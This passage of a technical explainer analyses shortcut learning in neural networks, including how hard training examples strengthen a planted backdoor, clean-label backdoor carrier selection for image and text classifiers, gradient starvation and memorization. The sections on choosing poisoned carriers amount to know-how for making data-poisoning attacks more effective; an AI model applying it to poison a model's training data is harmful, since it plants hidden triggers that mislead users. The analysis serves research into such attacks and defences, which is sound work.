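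Which carriers matter also depends on the shortcut. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) selected carriers using one pattern and then put a different pattern on them. Carriers selected with a cartoon cat also worked well with other patterns, but carriers selected with a picture of a coloured tube did not. Visibility may be one reason an image carries one shortcut better than another, since a bright line stands out more on a dark photograph than on a pale one. Mulchandani and Kim computed their scores before drawing the line, so the scores can't reflect how much it stands out.

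Mulchandani and Kim's injection results cover a line added to one class of tiny photographs and one word added to one collection of sentence pairs. Both shortcuts are artificial and nearly identical in every example that carries them, whereas real collars and eyeglasses differ in shape, size and position. ResNet20 is also very small by current standards. For natural shortcuts, they delete examples instead of adding the shortcut to chosen ones.

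### Are the hardest examples just mislabeled?

A more basic objection is that an image can have a high EL2N score either because the network can't make out the object or because it recognises the object but the label is wrong. Suppose someone draws a line on a photograph of a ship that is labelled "dog". Training on that photograph directly teaches the network that a ship with a line is a dog, which is what the test measures. If many of the hardest 100 images are like this, the experiment is about labels that contradict the object and shows much less about objects that are hard to recognise.

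Kim says in NC State's press release that the most difficult samples "can be noisy and ambiguous". Paul and colleagues found blurry pictures, strange angles, unexpected backgrounds and label errors among the CIFAR-10 images with the highest EL2N scores. When they randomized the labels of some images, the scores of those images tended to rise.

They also trained networks on 40% of CIFAR-10, trying different ranges of difficulty, and the best range left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. If those were spread evenly over the ten classes, there would be 50 in each. About half of the hardest 100 images in a class would then be ones that a network does better without, at least when it trains on so little data. (When Paul and colleagues kept 50% of the data, leaving out the hardest images no longer helped.)

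The definition of EL2N makes the problem worse. With ten classes, suppose that a network can't make out an image at all and gives each class a probability of 10%. The length of the residual is then

$$\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.95$$

Now take the ship labeled "dog", and suppose that the network gives "ship" 95%, "dog" 1% and each of the other eight classes 0.5%. The length is

$$\sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.95^2 + 8 \times 0.005^2} \approx 1.37$$

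The maximum EL2N score is 1.41. An image can score 1.2 in a single run only if the network gives some wrong class a probability of at least 44%. EL2N therefore ranks images that the network assigns to another class above images that it can't recognise. After ten epochs, a small network probably still misclassifies well over 2% of the images in a class, so the hardest 100 are probably all images that it assigns to another class. Some will be mislabeled, and others will be correctly labeled dogs that look like cats.

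The choice of the second class could matter for the same reason. If the hardest dogs look like cats, test images of cats with the line added would closely resemble the carriers. Adding the line to trucks is a more demanding test of whether the network has learned a general rule about the line. Testing all nine other classes would show how far the shortcut generalizes.

Networks use an extra cue to fit wrong labels when one is available. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) studied information that is available only during training, such as details about the person who labeled an example. In one experiment, this information identified the mislabeled examples and supplied the wrong label for each. The networks used it to fit those examples quickly, and as a result they learned the correctly labeled examples better. A line that appears only on images labeled "dog"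 is a less explicit cue, but it supplies the label in much the same way.

Doubtful labels and shortcuts can also occur together in natural photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that 63.8% of the shortcuts it identified in ImageNet were core features of some other class. It also looked at classes where networks were at least 20 points less accurate on images with a strong shortcut than on those with a weak one. In those classes, 42% of the strong-shortcut images contained more than one object, so the label named only one of several reasonable answers. Removing every ambiguous image would therefore make an experiment cleaner but less like some real datasets.

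CIFAR-10 also has its own shortcuts, which can raise EL2N scores as Fazla and Hashemi found with bird photographs. Ships usually appear on water, so a ship in a dry dock is a conflicting example even without a line drawn on it. The unexpected backgrounds that Paul and colleagues noticed fit this pattern. Some of the images that Mulchandani and Kim describe as having the hardest core features may show a clear object in an unusual place.

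### Separating difficulty from wrong labels

The most direct control would be to have several people label the hardest few hundred images in the class without seeing the original labels. The experimenter would keep only the images where these people agree with the original label, add the line to the hardest 100 of those, and repeat the experiment. If the spurious misclassification rate is still close to 100%, mislabeling isn't the explanation, but if it falls to a few percent, mislabeling caused most of the original effect.

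An experimenter could also create the difficulty by taking 100 easy images, whose labels are almost certainly right, and blurring them until their scores match those of the next-hardest group. The training set would also need some blurred images without the line, or the network might learn to rely on the blur. Blurring would separate obscurity from contradiction. Human labeling can't do this completely, because people may correctly label a dog that a network confidently classifies as a cat.

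Nobody seems to have published either version of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The reverse experiment, which uses clear images with deliberately wrong labels, is common in backdoor research, and Nguyen and colleagues note that networks learn a shortcut more effectively from such images than from correctly labeled ones. A contradiction between object and label is therefore enough for a strong effect. It remains unclear how much an image's difficulty adds to the effect when the label is right.

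Kirci and Gursoy (2025) come closest to answering this question in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. They used a separate model to estimate how well each text fitted its label, then used those estimates to choose which texts would carry the shortcut. They left the labels unchanged. They then measured how often the planted shortcut misled the final network, averaged over 48 combinations of network, dataset and shortcut.

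| Texts that carried the shortcut | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.2% |
| Model unsure, slightly favouring the given label | 55.2% |
| Model unsure, slightly favouring the other label | 53.1% |
| Given label least likely according to the model | 67.7% |

The model only just agrees with the labels on the texts in the second row, so these texts should include fewer labeling errors than those in the last row, which fit their labels worst. They still raised the rate by 13 points, about half the 25.5-point increase from the last row. This suggests that difficulty has its own effect, and that apparent contradiction between text and label adds roughly as much again.

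The split is only approximate. On one dataset, a collection of hateful and harmless comments, many of the networks had exactly 86.0% accuracy and were never misled by the shortcut, which suggests that they gave every comment the same label. Such failures were much rarer on the two film-review datasets. Averaging Kirci and Gursoy's results over only those two gives 43% for random carriers, 64% for uncertain but correctly classified ones and 71% for the worst-fitting ones, so nearly three quarters of the gain remains when the model's prediction matches the label. However, the model had trained on the same texts it classified. It may have partly memorized some wrong labels, in which case the second row contains more errors than it seems to.

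In the forgetting experiments in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, the carriers came from many classes and all received the same label, so most were mislabeled by design. Some still mattered much more than others, and wrong labels can't explain those differences. But the measure of forgetting reflected the pattern as well as the object, so the carriers that mattered most may have been images on which the pattern was hard to see. Checking the labels of the 100 hardest images by eye would be an easy first test of whether wrong labels could explain Mulchandani and Kim's result.

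## Why do hard examples have so much influence on what is learned?

Adding a line to 100 hard CIFAR-10 images misled the trained network far more than adding the same line to 100 easy ones. Much of this difference comes from the residual, which determines how strongly each example changes the weight on the shortcut. Two small calculations illustrate this, but they treat the network as a linear model with fixed features, so they don't prove that a deep network behaves the same way.

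### How hard each example pushes

Suppose a network classifies inputs as dog or ship, and the label $y$ is +1 for a dog and −1 for a ship. The network's score $f$ is positive when it predicts "dog" and negative when it predicts "ship". The margin $m = yf$ is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

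Suppose that a line in the image adds $wx$ to the score, where $x$ is the size of the line (zero if there is none) and $w$ is a weight that the network learns. Gradient descent changes $w$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = y\,x\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

Here $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the network gives to the wrong label, which is the size of the residual. An image without the line has $x = 0$, so it has no effect on $w$. The carriers all have the same label and the same line, so their effects on $w$ differ only in $\sigma(-m)$.

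| Carrier | Margin | Probability of the right label | Push, σ(−m) | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Undecided | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Misclassified | −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 1.25 |

Compared with a hundred carriers at margin 4, a hundred at margin 0 therefore push about 28 times as hard, and a hundred at margin −2 push about 49 times as hard. The push from one example can't exceed 1, so even a badly misclassified image pushes at most twice as hard as one at margin 0. The ratios are large mainly because the easy carriers, at margin 4, have almost no push.

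EL2N measures the same push at the network's output. With two classes, the residual vector has entries $-\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$, so its length is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma(-m)$. With ten classes, the length also depends on how the network spreads probability over the wrong labels, but is always between 1.05 and 1.41 times the total probability of those labels. Choosing the 100 images with the highest EL2N scores is therefore close to choosing the 100 that would push hardest on a shortcut at that point in training.

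The full gradient also depends on how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, which EL2N leaves out. Paul and colleagues found that this omission matters little after the first few epochs. The carriers' gradients with respect to $w$ all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel each other.

The figure of 28 describes a single moment in training. At the start, the network can't recognise anything, so easy and hard carriers push about equally. This fits the observation that networks learned the line early in both versions of the experiment. A carrier's influence over a whole run depends on the sum of its pushes. For example, an easy carrier might push at 0.5 for 2 epochs and at 0.018 for the remaining 158, while a hard one pushes at 0.5 for 80 epochs and at 0.018 for the remaining 80. The sums would be about 3.8 and 41, a ratio of about 11.

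Paul and colleagues derived a similar sum for a model with one output and fixed features, where an example's possible effect depends on its residuals added up over training. They found that in real networks, where the features change, the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights changed faster on high-scoring examples throughout training. This suggests that hard examples also do more to shape the features.

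### Why the network doesn't just memorize them

A large residual means the network still has something to fit, but doesn't determine how the network will fit it. The network could learn each hard dog from details found only in that photograph, in which case it would come to rely only slightly more on the line. Whether it does this or learns the line instead depends largely on how many examples share the line.

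Let $k$ carriers share a shortcut of size $s$, and let each also have private details of size $e$. All have the same residual $r$. In one step of gradient descent, every carrier pushes on the shortcut's weight, which moves by $krs$ (times the learning rate, the same for all features). That raises the score of each carrier by $krs^2$. The weight on one carrier's private details gets a push from that carrier only, so it moves by $re$ and raises the carrier's score by $re^2$. The shortcut's share of the total rise is

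$$\frac{k r s^2}{k r s^2 + r e^2} = \frac{k s^2}{k s^2 + e^2}$$

The residual cancels, so the share stays constant throughout training. It is the same fraction as in the linear regression with a few carriers, except that $e^2$ replaces the noise and the ridge penalty.

Suppose the line has size 1 and the private details have size 5, so $e^2 = 25$. Training raises the hard carriers' margin from −2 to 4, an increase of 6. At test time, the line is added to a ship that the network would otherwise classify correctly with a margin of 4.

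- With 100 carriers, the shortcut wins by 100 to 25. It supplies 80% of the rise, or 4.8, which is enough to turn the ship's margin into −0.8. The network now gives "dog" a probability of 69%.
- With 3 carriers, memorization wins by 25 to 3. The shortcut supplies only 0.64, and the probability of "dog" rises from 1.8% to 3.4%. The network has fitted the three dogs without learning much about the line.

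Now suppose the 100 carriers are easy, and the core features already bring them to a margin of 3.5. Only 0.5 of the margin remains to be learned. The shortcut still supplies 80% of that remainder, but this is now only 0.4, so the probability of "dog" for the ship reaches just 2.7%.

Core features can close the gap for easy dogs because thousands of images share those features. If 5,000 dogs with residual $r$ have a core feature of strength 1, one step raises a typical dog's score by $5{,}000r$ through that feature, compared with $100r$ through the line. If a dog is seen from such an odd angle that its core feature has a strength of only 0.01, its score rises by $50r$, half of what the line provides. If a dog looks like a cat, its core strength may be negative, so learning from ordinary dogs lowers its score and increases its residual.

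The real line gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. If pixel values average about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, then $s^2$ is about 8, because the line changes 32 values, and $e^2$ is at most about 190. A hundred carriers would favour the shortcut by at least 800 to 190, while a single carrier would favour memorization unless most of its apparent detail also occurred in other photographs. In a deep network, however, what matters is the sizes in its internal features rather than in raw pixels, and these depend on the architecture and change during training.

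### Gradient starvation

Researchers used the residual to explain why networks neglect the core feature when a shortcut is common before anyone used it to explain the effect of hard examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this neglect. In its setting, every training example has one feature and only some have a second. Once the network classifies by the common feature, the residuals shrink on all the examples, including those with the rarer feature, which leaves little signal for learning the rarer one.

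*Gradient Starvation* (2020) made the idea precise. Let $z_2^*$ be the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training and $s_1$ the strength of feature 1. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature makes the trained network respond less to the other. The paper proves this for the weaker of two features when the same examples contain both. The proof covers two-class tasks and very wide networks, whose internal features hardly change during training.

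The paper illustrates the effect with points in a plane that form two crescents. When a straight boundary can't separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight boundary can just separate them, the network ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer didn't bring the curved boundary back. The paper proposes penalizing large output scores instead of large weights. This limits the network's confidence, which leaves some residual error for learning the second feature.

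A calculation by Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, shows how severe starvation can be. Let $q$ be the share of conflicting examples. A network that uses only the shortcut, and uses it as well as possible, gives the right label a probability of $1-q$ on aligned examples and $q$ on conflicting ones. Its average residual is

$$(1-q)\,q + q\,(1-q) = 2q(1-q)$$

An untrained network has an average residual of 0.5, so the push towards the core feature has shrunk to $4q(1-q)$ of its original strength, where $q$ is the fraction of conflicting examples. That is 19% if one example in twenty is conflicting and 4% if one in a hundred is.

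Starvation delays learning of the core feature but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s, where the label was a complicated function of some positions and the shortcut was a simpler function of others. The networks eventually learned the core function perfectly, even when only 1% of examples were conflicting. However, they received fresh examples at every step, so they couldn't lower the loss by memorizing and never ran out of conflicting examples.

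The theory needs some adapting when only a few examples contain the shortcut. If 2% of dog images have the line, the other 98% keep training the core feature whether or not the network uses the line. Learning the core feature then suppresses learning of the shortcut, because the network has almost no residual left on the easy dogs once it recognises them. Hard dogs with the line are an exception because the core features don't fit them, so their residual stays large and they keep training the network to use the line.

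### A proof for the XOR model

Most of these arguments assume fixed features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* drops that assumption by analyzing a two-layer network in which both layers train at once from random initial weights. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all +1 or −1, and the label is the XOR of the first two. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which matches the label on all but a fraction $q$ of examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

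Early in training, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR feature both grow by a roughly constant factor per step. But the shortcut's initial boost is about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger, or 100 times if there are 10,000 coordinates. The network soon classifies by the shortcut alone. It is then about as confident in its wrong answers on conflicting examples as in its right answers on aligned ones.

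Call that confidence $\gamma$, so that aligned examples have a margin of $\gamma$ and conflicting examples a margin of $-\gamma$. The aligned examples push the shortcut weight $w$ up by $(1-q)\,\sigma(-\gamma)$ and the conflicting ones push it down by $q\,\sigma(\gamma)$. Since $\sigma(-\gamma) = 1 - \sigma(\gamma)$, the change per step is roughly

$$\Delta w \propto w\,\bigl(1 - q - \sigma(\gamma)\bigr)$$

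At $\gamma = 0$ the bracket is $0.5 - q$, and the shortcut grows exponentially. Growth slows as $\gamma$ increases and would stop at the balance point $\gamma = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is 2.9 if 5% of examples conflict. Meanwhile, the XOR weights barely grow because the aligned examples' residuals shrink as $\gamma$ increases.

Suppose a network trains for long enough that it would have learned XOR if the shortcut were absent. By the theorem, as $d$ grows, its accuracy on aligned examples approaches 100% and its accuracy on conflicting examples approaches zero. The theorem requires small starting weights, a small learning rate, and a large batch of fresh examples at every step. The most restrictive condition is that $q$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$. Conflicting examples are then so rare that the shortcut never reaches the balance point during the training period the proof covers.

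For a constant $q$, the paper reports simulations and an idealized calculation for a single unit. In simulations with 100 coordinates and enough conflicting examples, the shortcut weights grew, overshot the balance point and shrank again. Some units then learned XOR, but the shortcut never disappeared completely. In the idealized calculation, the XOR weight grows at a rate of $2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ while the shortcut is at its balance point. This rate is 0.28 at $q = 5\%$ and 0.09 at $q = 1\%$, so the XOR weight grows about three times more slowly with a fifth as many conflicting examples.

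The theorem is good evidence that training can favour a simple shortcut in a network that learns its own features. But it doesn't support the claim that a few examples matter most. Every input in the XOR model has an equally clear core feature, so there are no hard examples in the relevant sense.

### Why reliance on a shortcut can decline

The residual argument explains why a shortcut stops growing, but not why reliance on it would decline, as reliance on the line did in the CIFAR-10 networks with easy carriers. Since $\sigma(-m)$ is always positive, an aligned example may stop pushing the shortcut's weight up but can never push it down.

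Once the network's confidence in the shortcut passes the balance point, the conflicting examples' total push exceeds that of the aligned examples and can lower that confidence. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) report something like this with natural photographs in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using all the images at every step, and recorded the loss on each image. At a given step, they took the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them by eye. The images formed pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. In their plots, 20 images represent each group.

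The losses of the two groups moved in opposite directions. A step that strengthened "sky means plane" lowered the loss on planes with sky and raised it on other images with sky, and the next step did the reverse. The swings grew until they became visible as spikes in the loss on the whole training set. With ordinary small batches, the pattern was less regular because a batch may contain more of one group than the other.

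To track the sky feature, Rosenfeld and Risteski showed the network a plain sky-coloured image at intervals during training. The network's internal response to the image grew quickly at first, then slowly declined as the swings continued. When they trained another network with a very small learning rate, there were no swings and the responses to such features kept growing. They suggest that the swings weaken the feature. Whenever the network relies too much on sky, the birds and ships with sky have the larger residuals, so they dominate the next step.

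This shows that a few dozen images can strongly affect the course of training, but it is weaker evidence about where shortcuts come from. The method selects images because their loss changes a lot, so large swings in their loss are expected, though the fact that the images share features is informative. Rosenfeld and Risteski didn't retrain the network without these images, so we don't know whether it would have learned the same thing from the other photographs with sky. Some of the features, such as the wheels on both cars and trucks, are also useful. The paper mentions a link to spurious correlations only as a possibility.

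Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across many architectures and datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. They offer a related explanation, in which a large learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong answers on examples that conflict with the shortcut. At confidence $\gamma$, a conflicting example pushes $e^{\gamma}$ times as hard as an aligned one. In their version of MNIST with coloured digits, 2.5% of the training images were conflicting. Those images would supply about 16% of the total push at $\gamma = 2$ but 99% at $\gamma = 8$. With a small learning rate, they argue, the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the conflicting examples instead.

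Randomness in training may also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that they learned the colour before the shape. Smaller batches, which make each step more random, reduced the reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. Their theory models the examples as players in a game, where each example trains either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the core feature. It predicts that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut and that small batches favour the core feature. However, it assumes that these parts already exist. It also uses squared loss, whose residual, unlike that of logistic loss, changes sign if the score overshoots the label.

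None of these explanations fits the CIFAR-10 line very well. No other class had the line in training, so there were no conflicting examples, except perhaps a few images that happened to contain a bright vertical edge. The timing doesn't fit either, because the decline came after the tenfold cut in the learning rate at the halfway point, which reduces both overshooting and randomness. If large or noisy steps removed the shortcut, it should have faded in the first half.

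Weight decay can weaken a learned feature even without conflicting examples. It shrinks all weights a little at every step, so a weight stays large only if some examples keep pushing it back up. Hard carriers would do this for the weights that respond to the line and easy ones would not, which matches the difference between the two versions of the experiment. But the shrinkage per step is proportional to the learning rate, so it was ten times faster before the halfway point than just after it. If weight decay were the only cause, the decline should have come earlier.

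Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose weight decay as a general reason why networks abandon shortcuts, because they argue that shortcuts require larger weights than core features. Their experiments give this little support. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images as a shortcut and varied the strength of the decay. The time networks took to abandon the borders didn't follow the predicted formula. Accuracy on images without borders was 58–69% with the weakest decay, but 55–58% with the intermediate settings that should have worked best.

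The simplest explanation may be that the shortcut stays equally strong while the core features become stronger. Suppose the line adds 3 to the score for "dog". Early in training, the score for "ship" is only 2 higher than the score for "dog" on a typical ship, so adding the line changes the network's answer to "dog". If the gap later grows to 8, the answer is still "ship" with the line added, even though the weight on the line hasn't changed. A lower learning rate often lets a network fit the core features more closely, which is consistent with the timing. With hard carriers, the test ships would also become easier to recognise, but the carriers' residuals would keep increasing the weight on the line at the same time.

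Qiu and colleagues show that a network can stop making errors without losing the shortcut. In their experiments, the shortcut faded when about 40% of examples were conflicting, but it persisted when conflicting examples were rare, even after the network had learned the core feature. Their formula for the loss helps explain this. When the core feature contributes nothing to the score, the best shortcut contribution is $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, where $q$ is the fraction of conflicting examples. As the core contribution grows, the best shortcut contribution falls towards half that value. (The paper states that it falls to zero, but the formula gives half.) With 5% conflicting examples, it falls from 2.9 to about 1.5. A core contribution of 4 then classifies conflicting examples correctly with a margin of about 2.5, even though the shortcut remains.

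Errors can disappear because the shortcut has weakened or because the core features have come to outweigh it, and counting misclassified images can't distinguish the two. An experimenter could instead record how much the line changes the network's score on the same test ships after each epoch. If the change stays at 3 while the errors disappear, the core features have come to outweigh the line. If it falls towards zero, training has weakened the shortcut, and switching off weight decay would test whether weight decay is responsible.

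## Why do a few counterexamples often fail to correct the shortcut?

A training set with, say, fifty photographs of cows on sand often fails to teach a network to look at the animal, even though these photographs contradict the rule that grass means cow. The standard Waterbirds networks fitted practically all of their conflicting training examples but reached only 60% accuracy on new examples in their worst group. This is surprising because a conflicting example has a large residual for as long as the network gets it wrong, so it contributes a large gradient against the shortcut.

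*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reduces the problem to four points. Each photograph has a core coordinate, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and a background coordinate, +1 for grass and −1 for sand. However many photographs there are, they all lie on the four corners of a square. A maximum-margin classifier uses the straight boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training point. Here that boundary runs down the middle of the square, between the cows and the camels, and gives the background no weight. This is true even if 95% of the cows stand on grass, because a thousand photographs on one corner constrain the boundary no more than one does.

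The maximum-margin classifier matters because gradient descent on the logistic loss moves a linear classifier towards it, if training runs indefinitely and a straight boundary can separate the classes. The four-point problem also rules out two common explanations of shortcuts, because its core feature predicts the label perfectly and is as simple as the background.

Yet the same kind of classifier fails on real images. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier to separate MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, adding a coordinate to each image to represent the background. They expanded each image into enough random features for a straight boundary to separate the two classes. When they tested the classifier with the background reversed, its accuracy fell steadily as the correlation between background and class in the training data rose from 50% to 100%.

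### Exceptions are cheap to fit

Real digits vary, and a classifier needs larger weights to fit more of them. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the maximum-margin classifier (the length of its weight vector) grows with the number of training images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They didn't explain the growth but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult images.

Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the smallest norm with which the core features alone can classify every training example with a margin of at least 1, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the smallest norm that does this for the conflicting examples only. Since there are few conflicting examples, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is smaller. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights overall, so it has a reason to use the shortcut for the aligned examples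 and fit the exceptions separately. For a shortcut of size 1, its weight on the shortcut satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1$$

In the four-point problem, the two norms are equal, so the upper limit on the weight is zero and the classifier does not use the background. If $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is 90% of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the weight can be at most 0.11.

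The theorem explains why a classifier uses the shortcut, but its lower limit on $w_{\text{sp}}$ guarantees wrong answers only when the imbalance is extreme. Reversing the shortcut lowers an aligned example's margin by twice $w_{\text{sp}}$, so an example with a margin of 1 becomes an error once $w_{\text{sp}}$ exceeds 0.5. The formula guarantees a value above 0.5 only when $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is less than a sixteenth of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. If the squared norm grew in proportion to the number of images, conflicting examples would have to make up less than 0.4% of the data.

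A rough calculation shows where the reduction in the squared norm comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, 50 of which conflict with the shortcut, and every photograph has private details of squared size 25. Raising one photograph's score by $m$ through its private details then adds $m^2/25$ to the squared norm.

- With a weight of 1 on the shortcut, every aligned photograph has a margin of 1 and every conflicting one has a margin of −1. The 50 exceptions each need a rise of 2, so the squared norm is $1 + 50 \times 4/25 = 9$.
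- With a weight of 1 on the core feature, every clear photograph has a margin of 1. If the animal is unrecognisable in $h$ photographs, each of those needs a rise of 1, so the squared norm is $1 + h/25$.

The core feature is cheaper if fewer than 200 of the 1,000 photographs are unrecognisable. (The true optimum mixes the two strategies, so it shifts gradually and doesn't flip at 200.)

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with a line whose colour usually matched the class. When the colours stopped matching, accuracy fell by at least 10 points. In another experiment, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the label, then tested on green ones. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points, and they traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Both results fit the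 geometric explanation, but neither isolates it, because ordinary training has another problem that could also contribute.

### Gradient descent is slow to shed the shortcut

Real training stops long before it reaches the maximum-margin classifier. To see what happens in the meantime, go back to the four points and let $a$ be the weight on the animal, $b$ the weight on the background and $p$ the share of aligned examples. Under the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which closely resembles the logistic loss once predictions are confident, the weights change at the rates

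$$\frac{da}{dt} = p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = p\,e^{-(a+b)} - (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

Initially, $b$ grows at a rate of $2p-1$, which is 0.9 if 95% of examples are aligned. It stops growing when the two terms balance, at $b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.47. This is the same floor that Qiu and colleagues' loss formula gives when the core feature is strong. The counterexamples stop $b$ from rising but never bring it back to zero, so it becomes unimportant only as $a$ outgrows it.

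But $a$ grows more and more slowly, because the residuals shrink as the predictions improve. It is about 6.1 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 13 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so training for a thousand times as long reduces the ratio of $b$ to $a$ only from 0.24 to 0.11. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They proved that, in any of their easy tasks without a geometric skew, the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, multiplied by a factor that increases with $p$ and is zero when $p$ is 50%.

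The counterexamples do help here, since at $t = 1{,}000$ the classifier gives an ordinary cow on sand a comfortable margin of 4.6. But it still fails when the core feature is faint. For example, when a cow is half hidden and its feature has a fifth of the usual strength, the animal contributes 1.2 to the score and the sand contributes −1.47. The classifier also fails when the background is much more prominent in the test photographs than in training.

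Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical skew by building a control dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with an aligned shortcut and once with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the aligned versions until there were ten for every conflicting one. Duplicates don't change the geometry, so any extra reliance on the shortcut had to come from how gradient descent treats the proportions. A fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. The CIFAR-10 version had only 5,000 distinct images, which kept its overall accuracy low.

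### Upweighting, and the size of the model

An obvious remedy for too few counterexamples is to give each one more weight. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, reweighted the loss so that all groups counted equally, then varied the size of the model. They widened a small ResNet for CelebA, and for Waterbirds they used logistic regression on a growing number of random features computed from a pretrained network's output.

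| Benchmark | Small model, worst-group training error | Small model, worst-group test error | Models that fit all the training data, worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The small models did better on new conflicting examples because they couldn't memorize the old ones. The upweighted exceptions kept producing a large loss, which the models could reduce only by learning something that worked for both groups. A large model can fit the exceptions using details unique to each one, and after that the upweighting has little effect. In a linear model, once a boundary can separate the training data, upweighting has no effect on the maximum-margin classifier, just as adding copies of an example doesn't move its boundary.

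Sagawa and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large linear model can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds where a small one stays below a quarter. The theorem requires at least 100 conflicting examples and 2,000 aligned ones for each, or at least 200,000 aligned examples in total. Their simulations showed a gap with only 3,000 examples, 90% of them aligned. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large ones levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were balanced, larger models did better.

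Larger models do not always perform worse on minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every model size when they trained without upweighting. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned several families of pretrained image and language models and found that larger ones generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced.

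Results depended heavily on how the classes were balanced. Sampling the rarer class more often, or giving it more weight, made worst-group accuracy collapse over long training runs on CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of toxic and harmless online comments. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the conflicting examples in the rarer class, such as blond men in CelebA, because each was repeated so often. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse, which fits that explanation.

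### Memorization removes the reason to learn the core feature

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim about memorization, which is that spurious correlations do harm mainly when combined with it. In the paper's model, each example has a core coordinate that depends on the label $y$, a shortcut coordinate that depends on the background $a$, and $d$ coordinates of random noise that is different in every example. The background matches the label in a share $\rho$ of training examples and in half of the test examples. A factor $\gamma$ makes the shortcut larger than the core feature, so gradient descent learns the shortcut faster.

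In their simulation, $\rho$ was 90% and $\gamma$ was 5. Without the noise coordinates, the network first learned the shortcut and classified the aligned examples correctly. The conflicting examples then produced most of the remaining loss, and the network had to learn the core feature to reduce it, so it ended up accurate on both groups. With the noise coordinates, training began the same way, but the network fitted the conflicting examples through their noise. The loss went to zero before the network had learned the core feature, and it misclassified new conflicting examples.

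Bayat and colleagues also proved a theorem for linear models with a vanishing ridge penalty and a growing number of examples $n$. Training accuracy approaches 100% either way. If the noise coordinates vanish, the predictions on new examples approach the true label $y$. If they don't, the predictions approach the background $a$, so nearly every new conflicting example comes out wrong. This second part requires

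$$\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon \sqrt{d/m}$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the size of each noise coordinate and $m = \rho n$ is the number of aligned examples. Squaring both sides gives $m\gamma^2 \gg d\,\sigma_\epsilon^2$. This is the earlier comparison of shared with private features, and it means that the network learns the shortcut before it memorizes anything.

The inequality leaves out the core feature, but Fazla and Hashemi's condition compares it with the shortcut. If we treat the sizes in the simulation as strengths, the shortcut's strength after allowing for the exceptions is $5 \times (2 \times 0.9 - 1) = 4$. The core feature's strength is 1, so the network learns the shortcut first.

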